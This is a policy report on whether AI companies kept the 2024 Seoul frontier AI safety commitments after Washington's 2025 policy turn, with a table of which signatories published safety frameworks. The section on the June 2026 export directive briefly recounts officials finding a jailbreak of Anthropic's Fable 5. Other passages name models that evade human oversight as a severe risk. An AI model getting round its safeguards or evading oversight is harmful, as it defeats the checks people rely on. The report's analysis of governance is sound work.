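# Do AI companies' international safety pledges survive a change of policy at home? The Seoul commitments after Washington's turn in 2025

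## What did AI companies promise at Seoul, and what part did the text give their home governments?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary pledges by AI companies on the most severe risks of their technology. Sixteen companies made them to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more had joined by February 2025. Eleven of the twenty have their headquarters in the United States, whose government supported such pledges in 2024 and turned away from them in January 2025. The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. No law required a company to sign, and the document has no legal force of its own.

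Seoul was the second summit in a series. Britain had held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety, and the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that would test advanced models. The organisers billed Seoul as a "mini summit". Heads of government met by video, ministers met in person the next day, and attendance was lower than at Bletchley. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recount both meetings in *The AI Seoul Summit*.

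### The eight undertakings

Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is the only deadline in the text, which AGORA archived in September 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A safety framework is a company's public account of how it will look for the gravest dangers in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Some companies already had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tracks these documents, dates the first to September 2023.

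A framework sets thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger stronger safeguards or a stop once a model reaches them. Frameworks commonly use capability thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each model in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Seoul signatories could base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, provided it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed one.

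Paragraphs I to V concern the management of risk, which is Outcome 1 in the text.

- **I.** Companies assess the risks of a frontier model across its whole life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They take into account what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
- **II.** They set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close each model is to them. They also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
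- **III.** They set out how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by securing its unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.
- **IV.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They develop and deploy it further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
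- **V.** They keep investing in their ability to do all this, and follow the science and international standards as these develop.

Paragraph IV contains the promise to halt, the most demanding commitment in the document. The company itself sets the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether a safeguard is good enough. But the paragraph has no competitor clause, which would let a company relax its safeguards because a rival had gone ahead without comparable ones. The companies' text also doesn't define a severe risk. The next day, ministers offered as examples a model that gives non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight.

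In paragraph VI, the only one under Outcome 2 (accountability), companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs, and to keep their internal governance under review. Outcome 3 covers transparency. In paragraph VII, companies promise to report publicly on how they are implementing the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models, their framework and their adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsider takes part.

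The preamble qualifies these promises by saying that, given the evolving state of the science, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", in which case they will give their reasons in a public update. On a narrow reading, a company may improve its methods, for example by replacing a weak test with a better one, while the promises stand. On a wide reading, the words in brackets make the paragraphs themselves the approaches, so a company could rewrite even the promise to halt, as long as it explained the change and still managed risks "effectively". The wording leans towards the wide reading, because only the outcomes stay fixed and they are very general. Science is the only ground the sentence mentions for a change, but it does not clearly require a scientific reason. On either reading, a company that changed its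 approach without explaining why in public would breach the commitments.

### The signatories and their governments

The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The twenty signatories have six home governments between them.

| Home country | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
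| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Britain does not appear in the left-hand column because Google DeepMind, though based in London, is part of Google, which has its headquarters in California. So for eighteen of the twenty companies, the home government the text refers to is not one of the two governments that collected the promise.

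MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four additions on Friday 7 February 2025, when officials updated the web page of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Paris summit opened the following Monday, so the new signatories had a weekend to meet the deadline for a framework, if it applied to them. The page was updated less than three weeks after the change of president in Washington. The listing of two more American companies is weak evidence that they signed in spite of the new politics, since they may have agreed earlier. In its update of the same date, OpenAI said it "remains committed" to what it had promised at Bletchley and Seoul.

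### Where the home government comes in

Three of the eight paragraphs in the Seoul text mention home governments, in connection with evaluations, thresholds, international agreements and confidential information. A government's loss of interest has different consequences for each of these.

Under paragraph I, companies should consider the results of evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent testers, their home governments and other bodies those governments think suitable. On 29 August 2024, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), which then evaluated OpenAI's models o1-preview and o1, as did its British counterpart, UK AISI. If Washington had stopped testing, OpenAI would have had no US government results to consider and would not have broken its promise by going without them. It would still have had to do its own assessment. It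 could also have kept using British results, because the bodies listed in paragraph I are only examples.

Under paragraph II, companies should set thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. A company whose government has no opinion must still set thresholds and consult somebody, but it can choose whom. This is a loss if, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues, regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, particularly where the harm would fall on other people.

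Under the same paragraph, thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements" to which the home government is party. This is the only clause that lets a government change what a company has promised without the company doing anything, and in 2024 such a change looked possible. The United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement in Seoul on 22 May, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. If they had turned these proposals into an international agreement, American companies would have had to align their thresholds with it.

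Governments did not agree on international thresholds in time. In *AI risk thresholds*, published ahead of the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, was still urging them to take "first steps" towards such thresholds. That left mainly the older agreements that the ministers had named, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. These bind states whatever a new administration thinks of AI safety, but they contain no threshold for a language model. If a government loses interest in AI safety, the clause therefore gives its companies almost nothing to align with. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, so its three companies had even less to align with.

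The home government's role matters most for confidential information. Paragraph VII lets companies withhold material from the public, a limit that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out at the time. In exchange, they should share the details with "trusted actors", including their home government or a body it appoints, again "as appropriate". If the home government closes that body or stops asking, the company can give the information to someone else, such as UK AISI, or decide that sharing is no longer appropriate. Outsiders would have trouble telling which it had done, because they cannot see the withheld material.

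The rest of the document does not depend on the home government, so Washington's retreat could excuse very little under the text. An American company whose government had lost interest was still committed to publishing a framework, setting thresholds, reporting publicly and halting as promised. The retreat would directly affect which outsiders knew enough to check the company's compliance. The drafters seem to have assumed that a home government would either help or be uninvolved. They included nothing about a government that actively discourages such promises, and that pressure would come from outside the text, through contracts, regulation and access to officials.

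### No monitor, no penalty, no exit

The text gives nobody the job of checking whether the companies keep their commitments. In reply to a parliamentary question in July 2025 about what the technology department was doing to ensure that they did, the junior minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to honour their agreements and that UK AISI had ongoing discussions with all major developers about their frameworks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Such discussions may be useful, but they are not an audit, and Clark named no consequence for a company that fell short. In the same month, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, which could follow up with the companies between meetings. Outsiders have done some of the checking, including METR, which counted twelve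 of the twenty companies as having published a framework by December 2025.

The text sets no penalty for a breach, no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, such as a notice period or an official whom a departing company must inform. Without a formal exit, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that has abandoned the commitments from one that is merely late, and both can stay on the list. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) ranks the frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments, including Seoul, at the bottom of its sample of governance arrangements on institutional design, partly because companies revise them unilaterally. It still credits the laboratories with a real capacity to correct themselves and with building more safety infrastructure than any law required.

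Several people who welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, expected something firmer to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On this view, companies would keep their commitments at first to protect their reputations, and later because the law required it. The British government said in an answer to Parliament on 15 January 2025 that it intended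 to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models, building on the Seoul and Bletchley pledges (UK Parliament, 2025).

### What American companies had promised before

Much of the Seoul preamble was old. In it the companies also affirm a list of current best practices, and the list follows, item by item and often in the same words, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had secured in July 2023, which are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

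- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults
- sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
- protecting unreleased model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses
- marking AI-generated images and sound
- publishing reports on what models can and cannot do
- research on risks to society
- using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

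Seven companies made the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple a year later (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Nine of the eleven American companies that signed at Seoul, all but xAI and Magic, had already made them, so they were in part repeating to foreign governments what they had told their own. The thresholds and the promise to halt were not in the White House commitments.

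Unlike the Seoul commitments, the White House commitments state how long they last. The companies intended them to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, so a change of president alone does not end them. President Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments. Their scope is narrower than it first appears. Where a commitment in the July version mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the whole industry's current frontier. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead uses the company's own best model as the threshold.

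It is less clear what the companies promised at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of 2 November, records that ten countries, the EU and companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments also recognised their increasing role in ensuring outside evaluations of frontier models "developed within their countries", an early form of the role that the Seoul text gave home governments. In a press release, the UK government presented this as an agreed plan to test models before and after deployment. Computer Weekly later wrote that four developers had agreed to open their systems for testing before release, and cited a *Politico* report of April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. The chair's statement contains no such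 promise by any named company, so it is hard to say whether the three were breaking a promise or declining to do something they had never agreed to in writing.

The third of these earlier texts is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of eleven voluntary actions that the G7 governments issued in 2023. It overlaps heavily with the White House list, and Inflection AI welcomed it for that reason, describing it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as a way to make the White House pledges operate globally. The code tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it sets no thresholds, so nobody could say when a company had to stop. The G7 also promised to work on monitoring tools. On 7 February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental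 economic organisation, launched one, a channel through which companies can report what they have done under the code. According to MLex, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google backed it.

The White House commitments are the only ones on which companies have been scored systematically for the period before Washington changed course. Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each of the sixteen companies up to 31 December 2024, three weeks before the new administration took office. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, which Seoul's paragraph III also covers, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe.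 Even so, the companies could publicly show that they had kept only about half of their promises at a time when a sympathetic home government was asking for them. That is the baseline for measuring any decline after January 2025.

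## How did Washington and the AI summits turn away from frontier safety?

From January to July 2025, the Trump administration revoked the main federal policy on AI safety, declined to sign the statement from the summit after Seoul and renamed the government's testing institute. It kept testing models for dangers to national security, and its main policy documents from those months contained no instruction for companies to drop the Seoul commitments. The summits also moved away from severe risks, and in New Delhi in February 2026 companies signed pledges about usage data and language tests instead. The federal government partly renewed its concern in June 2026, when it asked to see powerful models before their release and then used export law against two of Anthropic's models.

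### The two orders of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 items to be revoked. The stated reasons for the revocations concern diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, not AI.

The revocation ended the legal requirement in Biden's order that developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations tell the government about its training, security and safety test results. Sharing those results with Washington became voluntary, as it had always been under the Seoul commitments. Trump kept the national emergency over malicious hacking, declared in 2015, which Biden's order had also addressed. He told Congress in March 2025 that it remained in effect.

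The companies' 2023 promises to Biden's White House survived because all 78 items are presidential orders or memoranda, and a company's promise is neither.

The replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 23 January. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump's advisers had to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that hindered the new policy, and grant exemptions where that took time. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

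The order's instructions are all for federal officials, not companies. It doesn't mention Seoul, and the word "safe" appears only once, in the title of the order that Trump had revoked. Under the review it required, agencies could keep any work that didn't conflict with the new policy. Neither order abolished the US AI Safety Institute, which was still open when the next summit began.

### Paris: a speech and a refusal

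The companies' safety frameworks were due by the summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. France, which co-hosted it with India, called it the AI Action Summit. The agenda had widened to include public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure, according to Singh in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the US AI Safety Institute, which might have spoken for Washington on the frameworks, did not take part.

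Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States on the second day. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He announced "AI opportunity" as his subject instead. Newspapers most often quoted his later line that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". They less often quoted a passage near the end, where he said his argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", only that the focus now had to be on opportunity. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), a sympathetic account on a conservative site, includes that passage.

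Most of Vance's complaints were about government regulation. He objected to the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states, which overlaps with what the companies had promised at Seoul about securing model weights. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, a lightly corrected version of the whole speech published by the GitHub user lmmx (2025), contains no reference to the Seoul commitments. Vance did say that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. This could have made signatories uneasy, since several of the largest are such incumbents, though he was talking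 about laws and they had made a voluntary promise.

Dozens of countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's closing statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable. The United States and Britain did not. Hallam reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) that their reasons differed. Vance objected to "excessive regulation". Britain was one of the two governments that had collected the Seoul commitments, and a spokesman for its prime minister said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

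The Paris statement also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. By declining to sign, Washington passed up a chance to endorse those commitments again, but it did not retract anything it had signed before, such as the ministers' statement at Seoul.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

By late May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. Five days later, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

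Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of the old institute, which could not impose standards on anyone. It wrote guidance and tested models by agreement with their developers, and CAISI was to do the same. The US Department of Commerce told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with AI companies, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI had given the old institute nearly the same role.

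CAISI also stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as NIST (2025) repeated to its advisory committee that month. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the AI Safety Institute's "core mission under a new name".

That is mostly right about the testing, but the mandate did change in two ways that matter for the Seoul commitments. The first is the range of dangers, since CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list covers weapons, one of the ministers' two examples at Seoul, but omits the other, models that evade human oversight, although the words "such as" would let CAISI study them. "Demonstrable" also fits awkwardly with a promise to set thresholds before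 a model reaches them. The two may still be compatible, because a test can demonstrate a capability that nobody has yet misused.

The other change is in foreign policy. CAISI was to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help secure US dominance of international AI standards. It was also to look for back doors and hostile influence in adversaries' AI systems. Resisting foreign rules was an added task for an institute founded to work with its British counterpart on testing. The Seoul commitments are not rules, so the mandate does not literally cover them, but companies would not have concluded from it that Washington wanted more promises to foreign governments.

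### The action plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race*, the plan that Trump had ordered in January. Most of it concerns faster innovation, data centres, energy and exports. It calls for removing rules that slow AI down and for cutting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on managing AI risk.

The plan still covers frontier risk more fully than Vance's speech did. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including from cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers for such work. It also recommends research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on keeping AI systems under control,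 because developers still have a poor understanding of how their models work internally.

The plan is less supportive of international pledges. It says too many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct" that do not reflect American values. This description could apply to the G7 code, which several American signatories of the Seoul commitments also support. The plan does not mention the Seoul commitments, either to criticise them or to ask companies to keep them.

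### Withdrawing support and opposing

A government can stop supporting a voluntary pledge without opposing it. It withdraws support when it no longer asks companies to keep the promise, praises those that do, or supplies what the promise depends on. It opposes the pledge when it forbids companies to keep it, refuses contracts to those that do, or threatens them. Opposition is far more likely to make a company break its word, and it also gives the company a better excuse.

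By this test, Washington withdrew support for the Seoul commitments in 2025 but did not openly oppose them. It openly opposed binding law, including foreign regulation and, later, the AI laws of American states. Its withdrawal was also uneven across the roles that the Seoul text gives a home government.

| Role of the home government at Seoul | What Washington offered by the end of July 2025 |
| --- | --- |
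| Evaluating models (paragraph I) | Voluntary testing by CAISI, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| Advising on thresholds (paragraph II) | A testing body that companies could consult, but no thresholds of its own |
| Making international agreements that thresholds should follow (paragraph II) | No new agreement on thresholds, and a preference for fewer international rules |
| Receiving information too sensitive to publish (paragraph VII) | CAISI, as industry's main point of contact |

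An American company therefore still had a federal office to deal with on testing and confidential information, but the government would no longer notice or mind if the company broke its safety pledge.

Official documents would not record a telephone call in which an official told a company to stop talking about safety, and companies can adjust to what they think a government wants without any instruction. Some in business welcomed the speech in Paris. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. A company that already found its Seoul promises inconvenient could have taken the speech as permission to set them aside. The public record supports that claim, but not the stronger one that the government pressured companies to do so.

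### New Delhi: from safety to impact

The next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from Seoul's focus on frontier safety. Singh says it was organised around diffusion, adoption and development. In their declaration, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), the governments refer to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles" and take note of a playbook on resilient AI infrastructure.

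Companies did sign the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February, as IANS reported in *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The name closely follows that of the Seoul document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with "Impact" in place of "Safety", but the contents of the two documents are much less alike.

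The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary New Delhi commitments. Under the first, companies help improve understanding of how people use AI in the real world, which governments want so they can plan for its economic effects. Under the second, companies work on testing AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments". The label fits the second slightly, since safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. But the reported terms include no threshold, no safety framework and no promise to halt.

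*India's AI Trajectory*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven participants. Seven had signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere. The other four are Indian. Nothing in the reported terms replaces or amends the Seoul text, so the seven took on the new promises in addition to the old ones. But attention at a summit is limited, and companies that might have had to answer for their frameworks were able to announce new and much easier commitments instead.

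American officials were active in New Delhi on matters other than frontier safety. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains meant to counter China. Britain and South Korea were already members, according to Fortune. The companies had made their pledges to these two governments, whose close work with Washington on AI in 2026 was on chips.

### Who was left to check

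When the Seoul commitments were made, the summits were the natural place for companies to report on whether they had kept them, because the only deadline in the text was a summit. But neither the Paris summit nor the New Delhi summit became a regular review. CAISI could test a model, but nobody had asked it to compare a company's conduct with the Seoul text, and testing one model gives little evidence of whether the company has set thresholds or made someone responsible for them.

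Britain had the best claim to check whether companies kept the Seoul commitments, because it was a recipient of them. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that Richards noted alongside the American turn. UK AISI continued to test frontier models, but it has no legal power over a company in California, and the British government has published no company-by-company account of who kept the commitments. Public checking was therefore left to outsiders such as METR.

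The loss of American support did the most harm where companies withhold details from the public under paragraph VII. CAISI could still receive those details, but outsiders could not tell whether it asked for them or compared them with the Seoul commitments.

### Federal concern returns in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron, in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), saw it as a sharp change of direction. The order focused mainly on cybersecurity. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists three elements: AI and cybersecurity, a voluntary framework for frontier models, and the prosecution of cybercrime. National security agencies would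 get early access to the models most capable of hacking but could not approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The order asked companies for voluntary access to the models themselves. It did not restore the requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked in 2025, that companies report on their models, including the results of their own tests. The new request was closer to paragraph I of the Seoul text, which has companies consider evaluations by their home governments, but it also set a time limit, which the Seoul text does not.

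Ten days later the government showed that it had other means of stopping a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export control directive to suspend access to them by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Export controls are laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for everyone, saying that this was the only way to be sure of complying.

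Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons, though from the company subject to the directive. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Chow, in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), likewise reported that officials had found ways past the safeguards. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

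Anthropic also said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that applying the government's standard to every developer would halt all new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, and the government did not publish its evidence. But the statement does establish that Washington was still testing frontier models before release in the spring of 2026, well into the period when it was supposedly indifferent to frontier safety.

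The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the government allowed some American companies to use Mythos 5, the same day that a new OpenAI model had a limited release, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June, after a Commerce Department review, the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

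For eighteen days, an American company was under tighter limits from its home government than it had set for itself. Washington's policy therefore did not always work against the caution that the Seoul commitments called for. Unlike the Seoul promise to halt, however, the directive rested on no published threshold, and it restricted access by the user's nationality rather than by what the model could do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

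The voluntary testing framework that followed from the June order was not transparent either. An official said in August that the administration had finalised it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it by 10 September, so the public could not read the document against which companies might soon be judged.

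In the same month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories are based in the two countries. Neither the dialogue nor the channel sets thresholds, but if the two governments ever agreed on some, all fourteen companies would be expected under paragraph II to follow them.

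## Did the companies publish the safety frameworks they had promised?

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR. They were nine of the eleven American companies and only three of the nine others (Naver, G42 and Cohere). Five of the American frameworks first appeared after President Trump took office, so Washington's retreat did not stop companies from keeping this part of the pledge. The frameworks vary widely in quality, however, and three of the twelve contain no capability thresholds, although the companies had promised to set thresholds.

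### The twenty signatories

Publication is the easiest Seoul promise to check, because an outsider needs only the company's website. The last column of the table shows whether METR found capability thresholds in each framework in December 2025. Rows without a 2026 date show the version METR listed then, which the company may have revised since.

| Signatory | Home country | First framework | Latest version | Thresholds |
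| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | United States | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 (2026) | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, Version 2; Frontier Governance Framework added May 2026 | Yes |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | Yes |
| Magic | United States | 2024 | AGI Readiness Policy | Yes |
| Meta | United States | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework | Yes |
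| Microsoft | United States | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes |
| Amazon | United States | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes |
| xAI | United States | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) | Yes |
| NVIDIA | United States | By March 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No |
| IBM | United States | None (governance summary, February 2025) | | |
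| Inflection AI | United States | None | | |
| Naver | South Korea | 2024 | AI Safety Framework | No |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | None (framework for on-device AI, February 2025) | | |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None | | |
| Cohere | Canada | By March 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No |
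| Mistral AI | France | None | | |
| Zhipu AI | China | None | | |
| 01.AI | China | None | | |
| MiniMax | China | None | | |

The number of companies with published frameworks stopped rising soon after the Paris deadline. METR already had twelve policies to compare in March 2025, according to a passage of its report reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*, and it still had twelve in December. Companies already among the twelve issued new documents in 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists five Anthropic versions from that year, v3.0 to v3.4. OpenAI (2026) added a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, and kept the older one as its foundation. The count is therefore probably still twelve, though a company could have given a framework to a regulator without publishing it.

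IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), published three days before the Paris summit, mentions that the company signed at Seoul and describes how its governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". It covers ethics principles, data management and a guide to IBM's Granite models, but gives no level of capability or risk at which IBM would strengthen its safeguards or stop. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, therefore describes IBM as having summarised its existing practices.

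Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about AI on consumer devices. Samsung tests its models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a red team attack them, but it sets no thresholds for severe risks. The company may not have meant the framework as a response to the Seoul commitments. On its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, Samsung counts the framework towards the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", a different promise, which Anthropic lists separately from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in its record of voluntary pledges.

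Both companies could argue that they don't build frontier AI, the only kind the commitments cover. That would excuse them from testing models they don't have, but it is a weaker excuse for not publishing, since a short document could have explained which models would count as frontier and what the company would do if it built one. With IBM and Samsung included, the total rises to fourteen, and Inflection AI is the only American signatory without a published framework.

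### Companies with the same home government

American companies did much better than the rest at publishing their safety frameworks in February 2025, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies published because their home governments wanted them to.

Companies with the same government also behaved differently. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published a framework with thresholds and the Technology Innovation Institute published nothing. South Korea was one of the two governments that collected the pledge, but Naver's framework has no thresholds and Samsung's is about phones and appliances. France hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due, and its one signatory, Mistral, did not produce one. (Mistral also came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).)

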